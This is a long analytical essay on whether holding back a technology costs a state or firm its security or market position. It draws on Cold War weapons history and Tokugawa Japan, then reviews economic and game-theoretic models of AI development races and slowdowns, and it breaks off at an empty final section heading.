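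The effect of a rule also depends on whether it restricts sales or production. The FDA's rules covered every drug sold in the United States, so a company could not escape them by moving to Switzerland. The German restrictions applied to factories, so Hoechst could avoid them by building in France. Germany imported genetically engineered medicines while its own companies struggled to make them, and Europe fed its animals imported modified soya throughout its halt on new crops. Limits on research, like limits on factories, can be avoided by moving abroad. Scientists had no reason to move during the 1974 moratorium, but only because their colleagues abroad had stopped too.

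## Did restraint in developing weapons cost states their security?

A country that holds back a weapon risks defeat or blackmail, which are more serious than the jobs and exports it might lose by slowing an industry. The United States considered giving up the hydrogen bomb, stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years, and abandoned biological weapons, all while the Soviet Union was its main rival. In a much older case, Japan supposedly gave up guns, and in 1853 it faced modern American warships.

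### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do.

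On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although it gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members wanted the United States to promise never to build the bomb, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two present, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

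The advisers also argued that restraint was safe because, if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. While holding back the hydrogen bomb, they wanted to speed up most other weapons work, and recommended making more nuclear explosive, building more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on using a little fusion fuel to make atomic bombs more efficient.

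The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. The chemist Harold Urey agreed reluctantly. "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race," he said, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). President Truman decided to go ahead on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. According to a 1982 account in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded, he said, "We have no choice."

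### York's reconstruction

The physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what would probably have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He published his reconstruction in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and in his book *The Advisors* (1976). In both of his main scenarios, the United States holds back and the Soviet Union ignores its example.

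| | What happened | York's most probable case | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large American atomic bomb (500 kilotons) | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| First Soviet bomb with fusion fuel (400 kilotons) | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American multimegaton bomb | November 1952 (10 megatons) | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
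| First Soviet multimegaton design | November 1955 (1.6 megatons at reduced power) | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York assumed that the United States would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953 at once and started a crash programme then. He expected the programme to take 25 to 32 months, because the country would have had better computers and more experience with fusion fuel than in 1950. In his worst plausible case, the first American superbomb would have come between two months before the Soviet one and five months after it.

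York argued that a few months would not have mattered, because a country usually needs several years to turn a prototype into many weapons. The United States could also produce weapons faster, and it would have had its 500-kiloton atomic bombs in the meantime. The advisers had estimated that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy about 100 times the area. By that estimate, the Soviet bomb of November 1955 would have destroyed about twice the area of a 500-kiloton bomb, or about three times the area at full power. By then the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 200.

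In York's most probable case, the United States would have stayed ahead, because Soviet scientists would have had no American hydrogen bomb tests to learn from. In reality, they learned from the tests that a much better design existed, and they may have found clues about it in the fallout.

### Would waiting have been dangerous?

York wrote before Soviet records became available, and those records partly support him. In *The Race Accelerates* (1996), Goncharov recounts how he and his colleagues developed the bomb of November 1955. Soviet scientists began looking in 1952 for a two-stage design, in which an atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel. In January 1954 they had still not realized that the atomic bomb's radiation could do this. On 1 March the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb, which convinced them that an effective design existed, and they found it within about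 two months. Without American tests, they would probably have taken longer.

However, the Soviet Union had another way to build a very powerful bomb, which did not depend on the discovery of 1954. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, report that by August 1955 it had a larger version of its 1953 design ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. The Soviet Union might therefore have been first to explode a megaton bomb even in York's most probable case. But each bomb of this design needed about four times as much nuclear explosive as the two-stage bomb, which would have made it hard to build many.

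The Soviet Union might also have found the two-stage design earlier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it, had worked on a related idea at Los Alamos in 1946. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, warned in 1952 that Soviet scientists might therefore be well ahead. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, thinks it was lucky that in March 1949 the head of the Soviet programme, Lavrenti Beria, refused to show Fuchs's material to the physicist Igor Tamm, whose group included Andrei Sakharov. But according to Goncharov, Beria had the material sent to Tamm a year later, and the Soviet programme still took four more years to find the design. Despite the real danger, York's worst case seems a reasonable guess.

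York's case is weaker on missiles. The American Atlas needed a light hydrogen bomb and the Soviet R-7 did not, so a later start on the bomb would probably have delayed only the Atlas, and the United States would have had to rely on its bombers for longer.

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, believed that the Soviet Union would not have given the United States time to catch up. Bundy called this almost surely nonsense, but he still thought Truman had made the right choice given the options he had, because no president could have avoided severe political damage if he had given up the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead. The panic over Sputnik a few years later suggests that Bundy was right about the politics.

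### Could restraint have stopped the race?

Even York thought American restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement on the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov wrote in 1989 that Stalin would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have exploited it. Soviet research was also under way before the American debate. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the government ordered studies of the bomb in June 1948.

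But those orders were to find out whether such a bomb was feasible. Soviet leaders decided to build one only in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision. They might have done so anyway, because the success of their first atomic bomb had freed scientists for other work. Still, the timing suggests that Truman's announcement sped up their decision.

Bundy thought that Truman should have offered the Soviet Union a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Without a test, neither country could have been sure that its design worked, and each would have detected any large explosion by the other, so the United States would not have had to trust Stalin. Because both could have continued theoretical work, the United States would not have had to start from nothing if he broke the agreement. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something similar, but no one developed the idea for Truman.

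By going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, the United States gained a lead of about three years. Goncharov argues that the Soviet Union had caught up by 1955 and was ahead in some respects. For example, it dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft that year, and the United States did not do so until 1956.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union tried halting nuclear tests in 1958. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while negotiators worked on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union tested until early November and then stopped too. The moratorium had no treaty or inspections behind it. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. In 1960, France, an American ally, exploded its first bomb.

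The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a scientist who helped run the American tests. The largest bomb was the most powerful any country has exploded. Its yield was about 50 megatons according to Russian accounts, though American estimates at the time were higher.

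President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared to resume testing for many months while it negotiated. But Sakharov wrote that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists of the decision to resume on 10 July, about seven weeks before the first test. They could prepare so many tests in that time only because their laboratories had stayed busy during the moratorium.

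The United States was much less prepared than the Soviet Union to resume testing. It had dismantled most of its testing facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. Ogle recounts that in mid-1960, work on readiness at the Nevada site gave way to research on detecting underground explosions. The United States managed a small underground test on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed. It could not test large bombs underground, and it did not begin atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began.

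Kennedy's televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962) described what the Soviet Union had gained from its 1961 nuclear tests. More than half were for new weapons, especially bombs powerful for their weight. Before the moratorium, the United States had carried out 20 tests of one megaton or more, and the Soviet Union 16. The 1961 series raised the Soviet total to 30. The Soviet Union had also studied how high-altitude explosions affect radar and communications, which would help it develop missile defences. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had found that the Soviet Union was catching up.

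The United States gained less from the moratorium. It kept its lead in smaller weapons, which Kennedy said were still unmatched, and its laboratories kept designing new ones. But by 1962 it had some 30 weapons that it had developed since 1958 and not fully tested, according to Time's *The Atom*.

One of the more serious problems was in the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Its designers had to rely on a mechanical safety device that they could not test in a nuclear explosion during the moratorium. In the mid-1960s, inspectors found that the device had deteriorated and that many of the warheads would probably have failed.

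The moratorium still seems to have done little harm to America's overall position. Kennedy said that the Soviet tests alone had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, and that it would need two or three years to make full use of the results. The United States resumed atmospheric testing within eight months. In 1961 it had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 2,500. If the United States had kept testing, the Soviet Union would surely have done so too, and might have improved its large bombs even sooner. The moratorium could have done more harm if the arsenals had been closer in size, or if the United States had taken several more years to respond.

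American leaders concluded that they must never again be unprepared. Kennedy said the country would not accept another moratorium without inspections. He also rejected simply staying ready, because good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He repeated the warning in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), but said this time the country was maintaining its ability to resume.

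That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government continued underground tests, kept its laboratories strong, improved its ability to detect violations, and stayed ready to test in the atmosphere. The treaty therefore did little to slow weapons development. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty aided weapons development by making underground tests routine.

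Kennedy was probably too pessimistic about keeping laboratories ready. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but it kept the Nevada site and paid its weapons scientists to study ageing warheads with computer models and smaller experiments, which gave them useful work whether or not tests resumed. But this costs billions of dollars a year, so it is not an easy way to save money on weapons.

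### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered American stocks destroyed. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker describes the review that led to this decision. Critics argued that the weapons acted too slowly for most battles and depended too much on the weather. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Some officials also feared that American research would help poorer countries develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction, much as the Royal Navy had feared that its experiments would encourage other navies to build submarines.

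In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, the American military found that one aircraft could spread a biological agent over a very large area. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which might have worked, but he already had a more reliable weapon for the same purpose.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons but has no inspection system. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

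In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed contaminated meat. Britain and the United States understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

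Even so, the programme seems to have brought the Soviet Union no strategic advantage. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), found little evidence of a clear Soviet plan for using the weapons. The Soviet Union could not deter or threaten anyone with them without admitting that it had broken the convention, and attacking the United States with them would have risked nuclear war. The programme also used up money and skilled biologists.

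Cheating gave the Soviet Union no advantage in peacetime, but its biological weapons could have given it one in a war. Soviet forces might have attacked a population that had no vaccine against the strain, or infected crops and livestock in a way that looked natural. A threat of nuclear retaliation is much weaker if the victim cannot tell who attacked, or whether anyone did.

An American stock of biological weapons would not have helped much against such an attack, because the weapons do not protect people from infection. Vaccines, medicines and better intelligence could have reduced the danger, and the convention allowed all of them. The United States therefore lost little by giving up its weapons, though its failure to discover what the Soviet Union was doing may have been more harmful. American restraint also failed to reassure the Soviets. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed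 the United States was cheating too.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known account of a country abandoning a useful weapon is Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon learned to make them in large numbers. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used perhaps 3,000 gunners to win the battle of Nagashino. Perrin believed that by the end of the century, Japan had more guns than any European country.

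Peace came soon after 1600 under the Tokugawa shoguns, a family of military rulers. According to Perrin, from 1607 they brought gunmaking under central control, required official permission for orders, and gradually bought fewer guns. Perrin thought the samurai, the warrior class, welcomed this because a peasant with a gun could kill a skilled swordsman. They also valued the sword as a symbol and a work of art. Japan's armies last used guns in large numbers to put down a rebellion in 1637–38, and then hardly fought for two centuries.

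Historians have since shown that Japan kept its guns. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how villagers kept many of them to drive away or kill animals that ate their crops. Regional lords also kept guns in their arsenals, and samurai studied gunnery. Soldiers stopped firing at one another mainly because the wars had ended. The shoguns controlled guns to prevent rebellion and had no foreign arms race in mind. But Japan's gun technology fell behind, and its smiths were still making matchlocks, which are fired with a burning cord, long after European armies had replaced them.

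For a long time, Japan's restraint did it no harm. In 1640 the government executed 61 members of a Portuguese mission, and Portugal did not retaliate. But in 1808 a British warship entered Nagasaki harbour and demanded supplies, and the local forces were too weak to stop it. Japan's leaders knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842. Some regional lords began to copy Western cannon, but the country had made only limited progress by July 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four American warships.

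Perry returned with a larger fleet in 1854, and Japan agreed to open two ports. Further treaties in 1858 limited its control over tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Japan did not regain full control over its tariffs until 1911. This was a serious loss of strategic position, even though Japan avoided becoming a colony.

Better guns might not have stopped Perry from forcing Japan to open its ports in 1854. His advantage was in steamships and heavy naval guns, which depended on coal, iron and modern engineering. China had never given up guns, and it did worse. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Tonio Andrade attributes China's military decline partly to a long period of relative peace. Japan's rulers probably did more damage in the 1630s, when they banned most foreign travel and restricted shipbuilding. If they had let merchants keep trading overseas, Japan might have needed a modern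 navy and had people who knew how to build one.

Japan then caught up quickly. Regional lords and the government bought several hundred thousand foreign guns in the 1860s, and Japan defeated Russia in 1905. It had skilled metalworkers and an educated elite, and it could buy from several competing countries. It was also lucky that wars elsewhere kept the Western powers busy. A stronger attempt at conquest in the 1850s might have left it no time to recover.

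### When is restraint cheap?

| | Value of the weapon held back | Substitute | Time to discover the rival's move | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, in York's worst case | High, but limited in the first years | Large atomic bombs | Days | 25 to 32 months |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Moderate | Existing nuclear weapons | Days | Two weeks underground, nearly eight months in the atmosphere |
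| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | About 17 years | No response in kind needed |
| Modern arms in Japan | High by 1853 | None | Japan had decades of warning | Several decades |

A state can hold back safely if it can discover a rival's move and respond before the rival has enough weapons to exploit it. In York's worst case, the United States would have needed up to 32 months to respond after the Soviet test of 1953, but the Soviet Union would have needed several years to build a large force of hydrogen bombs. If the United States had taken 17 years to notice, as it did with Soviet biological weapons, the same delay could have been disastrous.

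A state that gives up a weapon has less need to detect cheating or respond quickly if it has a good substitute. The United States could deter most biological attacks with nuclear weapons even when it did not know that the Soviet Union was cheating. Japan, by contrast, could see that Western countries were far ahead, but it had nothing that could stop their ships, and it had let the skills it needed fall too far behind.

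States most readily give up the weapons they value least, so the historical record probably makes restraint look safer than it is. The United States gave up biological weapons when it had little use for them, but went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, which was much more valuable. The argument that it could safely have waited on the hydrogen bomb depends on York's reconstruction of what would have happened if it had.

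## What do models of races say about when slowing down pays?

No race in which an accident might ruin every competitor has ever finished, so economists and philosophers have built models to study how one might end. In most models of AI races, the risk of such an accident is the main reason to slow down.

### How a prize for being first erodes caution

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winning team's level of care. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing, while a team that loses to a safe rival still gets something, unless the teams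 are complete enemies.

Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If losing safely is worth nothing to either team, the leader can raise its level of care only to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it took more care, its rival could overtake it and still have some chance of a safe win. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning, the leader can raise its level of care to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A leader can therefore take more care the further ahead it is, and less care the more it would lose by coming second.

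Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can grow with the number of teams, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. These results depend on the assumptions that the race has a single winner and that each team chooses its level of care only once, so it cannot offer to be careful for as long as its rival is.

### When will two firms slow down together?

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop both assumptions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and neither ever wins outright. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. No disaster can happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes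 it, both face a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one of them passed the threshold.

Racing raises a firm's profit at a rate alpha, and its rival's racing lowers that profit at a smaller rate, beta. Suppose alpha is 20% a year, beta is 10%, and a firm that chooses safety moves at half speed. Both firms discount future profits at 15% a year. They start level at the threshold, each earning $1 billion a year.

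If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year until disaster strikes. If both pace, moving exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year without any risk. Pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or $10 billion, to each firm. Racing is worth 1/(0.05 + hazard rate), which is more than $10 billion only if the hazard rate is below 5% a year.

| Hazard rate while racing | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What can last |
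|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $10 billion | $14.3 billion | Only racing |
| 8% a year | $10 billion | $7.7 billion | Racing or pacing |
| 15% a year | $10 billion | $5 billion | Only pacing |

Below 5%, the firms cannot sustain pacing because either one can guarantee itself at least the racing value by racing. In general, this threshold is (1 − g) times the difference between alpha and beta.

Between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace. Pacing is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. If one speeds up, the other sees this and races too, so the firm that sped up gets only the lower value of joint racing. But racing is also an equilibrium. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm that drops back while its rival races on loses profit without reducing the danger. Both firms may therefore race even though they would rather pace, because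 each expects the other to race.

Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard rate exceeds 10% a year, because a firm with a small lead then gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. Until the rival catches up, the leader can keep both firms safe by staying at the threshold. Pacing for a month avoids a month of risk, but it permanently costs the firm half the profit growth that a month of racing would have brought. With these figures, pacing is worthwhile once the hazard rate exceeds half of alpha, which is 10% a year.

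Slowing down can be worthwhile in this model, but it does not preserve a lead. When the leader slows down, its rival keeps racing until it catches up, and the two then stay level. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing even after catching up may not slow down. In one example with an intermediate hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down would give such a leader about 1.5% less value than racing.

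Firms also have to slow down early, because capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. With a hazard rate of 8% in the example above, two evenly matched firms would wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 2.3 years. If it took longer, they would do better to keep racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall from 5% to 2% and from 10% to 4%.

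These results depend mainly on the assumptions that a disaster ruins both firms and that neither can win permanently. They also assume that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need the most capable models to make progress on safety, slower development would delay that progress too, so pacing would achieve less. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to pace.

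### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies often have better models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close. A longer delay makes secret racing more tempting.

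In the example, pacing can survive a delay of up to about eight years if the hazard rate is 8%, but only about two years if it is 6%. These limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If profits, risks and discounting all moved ten times faster, the limits would fall to about ten months and two and a half months, respectively. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models.

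This seems to conflict with Armstrong and his colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. But the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns the race is close can respond only by taking less care. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to what they see, which discourages cheating. Openness therefore helps when rivals have time to respond to each other, but may do harm otherwise.

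### What if the winner takes everything?

Politicians who oppose a slowdown often assume that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will dominate everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. The model measures the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win.

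In a winner-take-all race between two equally capable states, where luck matters little, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause. A state that races alone raises its chance to 82% but creates a 12% chance of disaster. Racing alone stops being worthwhile, and a mutual pause becomes stable, once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

A state whose rival is already racing has much less reason to pause. Pausing would cut its own chance of winning from 50% to 18%, while the chance of disaster would fall only from 15% to 12%, because the reckless rival would probably win. Pausing would be worthwhile only if a disaster were nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good. Between these two limits, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do.

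| Equally capable states | Cost of disaster at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which a mutual race stops being stable |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser to a safe winner keeps 30%, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A clear lead can make agreement harder. In a predictable, winner-takes-all race, a leader might have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. It would pause, even alone, once the harm from a disaster reached about 1.4, because it would probably still win. Its rival would not join until the harm reached about 3.6, so between those two values only the leader would pause.

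The model is mainly useful for estimating how bad a disaster would have to be before a state should pause, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If racing carried a risk of only 5% and gave a correspondingly smaller advantage, the limit for a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

In the model, a state that "pauses" can still win, and if both pause, one of them safely ends up with superintelligence. The model therefore describes two states developing AI carefully, and is little help in judging a ban that stops development altogether. Two of the model's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a ban.

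### Do labs race for the prize or because they share the danger?

A company might race to win the market, or because its competitors would bear part of the harm if something went wrong. The economist Li Gan tries to separate these motives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

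| | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Under a common rule, the companies would keep slowing down until another month of delay cut the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by only 0.25 percentage points. A company choosing for itself would refuse any month of delay that cut it by less than about 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, impatience accounts for 0.25, and another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the better chance of winning the market by not delaying.

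Removing the prize for speed would therefore reduce the risk by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 under a common rule. But the two motives reinforce each other, so the share of the difference in risk explained by the prize depends on which motive Gan removes first. If companies already took full account of the danger they created, the prize would explain only 39% of the difference. Averaging the results from the two orders gives 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

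Gan finds that one company slowing down achieves much less than a common rule. Its rivals slow only part of the way, and if it slows only slightly, they hardly respond. Putting more computing power into safety does not fully solve the problem either. If every company raised the share it used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but companies would also race faster. Gan expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

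In the model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Easy copying removes the reason to race, although imitation is usually seen as a problem. But the model leaves out foreign companies, which could use the same discoveries.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that companies in the model race at the assumed speed. That choice is the main reason the prize plays such a large role, because impatience and shared danger alone cannot explain such a fast race. The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge grows steadily with time. Without that growth, slowing down would increase the danger by leaving companies with risky systems for longer.

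### How people behaved in an experimental race

Real people may not act like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had online volunteers play competing technology companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who was ahead then won a 100-point prize, but every unsafe choice had raised the winner's risk of losing everything.

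The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. Falling behind had a weaker and less consistent effect. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead; p = 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). But in a simpler analysis that did not separate rounds by the players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to take risks. The paper's title therefore claims more than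 its data support.

The copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of races, in which each side slows down only if it expects the other to. A company that speeds up or holds back may lead its rivals to do the same. But the experiment is a poor test of a slowdown because players could not pause, and an accident hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Two players who both chose unsafe development also earned twice as much each round as two who both chose safety, so they had less reason to cooperate than companies facing a shared disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns do not prove cause and effect.

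### Could a compulsory delay backfire?

In the draft paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) argues that if governments tried to slow a race by making companies wait before releasing a new model, the models would be worse. Qi considers two companies that improve their models over time, where the first to release gets more of the market. The rule requires each company to announce that its model is finished and then wait, without improving it in the meantime. Qi concludes that companies would announce earlier. If they would otherwise have released after 12 months, a three-month wait would lead them to stop work after nine months and release a less finished, more dangerous model at the same time as before.

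The result holds only if development stops at the announcement. If engineers could keep working during the wait, or regulators used the wait to find faults, the delay could improve the model. Even if development does stop, the conclusion is doubtful, because a delay that applies to both companies postpones their profits equally and does not change who comes first. By the paper's formula for profits, each company should finish its model when it would have anyway and release it three months later. Companies might stop early if they had promised investors a fixed launch date, but the paper's analysis does not include such a promise.

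Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, which stops companies from gaining by releasing unfinished work. The practical difficulty is defining it. According to Qi, the European Union has repeatedly been late in writing the technical standards for its AI law.

### When does an early lead compound?

The risk a leader takes by slowing down depends on whether early leads in AI fade or grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two economies after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which it treats as AI that can replace human workers in any job. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance by its own efforts.

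Three feedback loops can produce this in the model:

- Better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
- Using AI widely generates experience that improves it, and better AI then encourages wider use.
- Higher income pays for more computing hardware, which allows wider use and faster learning.

Copying and the spread of knowledge counteract all three loops. Suppose on their own they would close 20% of the gaps in both technology and use each year. If each gap also added 30% of its own size to the other, two equal gaps would grow by 10% a year. If each added only 10%, they would shrink by 10% a year. The second loop can therefore make a lead permanent even if AI never speeds up its own development.

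Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations over 20 years, each with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Averaged across all the scenarios, the lead eventually faded in 21% of runs, while in 51% the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower. In the remaining 28%, the lead compounded but did not reach that level, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. More than 60% of the range for technological feedback assumes that better AI speeds up its own improvement, and in the model that alone is enough to make a lead compound. The ranges and totals allow a rough estimate of how much this matters:

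| | Lead faded | Lead compounded, but by less than 100-fold | Gap reached 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 21% | 28% | 51% |
| AI speeds up its own improvement | 0% | About 22% | About 78% |
| AI does not speed up its own improvement | About 56% | About 38% | About 5% |

The length of the initial head start mattered less. Extending it from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from about 42% to 60%, but the share in which the lead faded stayed between 20% and 24%. A leader that slows down for a few months should lose little if leads fade. But if leads compound, even a three-month advantage can grow very large, so a leader whose rival gets ahead during the slowdown might never recover.

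Trying to recover later may not work either. Sytsma modelled a follower that acts once the leader is five times as rich, for instance by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the strongest measures prevented it in 93% when AI did not speed up its own improvement, but in only about 12% when it did. A country that plans to slow down and catch up later would therefore need to know whether AI will speed up its own improvement.

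Sytsma assumes that AI stays under its operators' control and that nobody misuses it. The model can therefore show what a country might lose by falling behind, but it leaves out any loss of control or misuse that the country might avoid by slowing down. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, but finds that a decisive advantage is still possible when this assumption is relaxed.

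Roussel and colleagues' model helps connect the two risks, because the value of winning depends on whether leads last. Suppose two states are equally capable and the outcome is fairly predictable. A mutual pause is then stable when the loser to a safe winner gets more than about 60% of what the winner gets, even if a disaster would only wipe out both sides' gains. If the loser gets nothing, the pause is stable only if a disaster would be much worse than that. Evidence that AI leads fade would therefore strengthen the case for slowing down. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is harder to interpret, because it would raise the value of a lead and might also raise the risk of losing control.

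## What would an AI slowdown cost the country or company that slowed?

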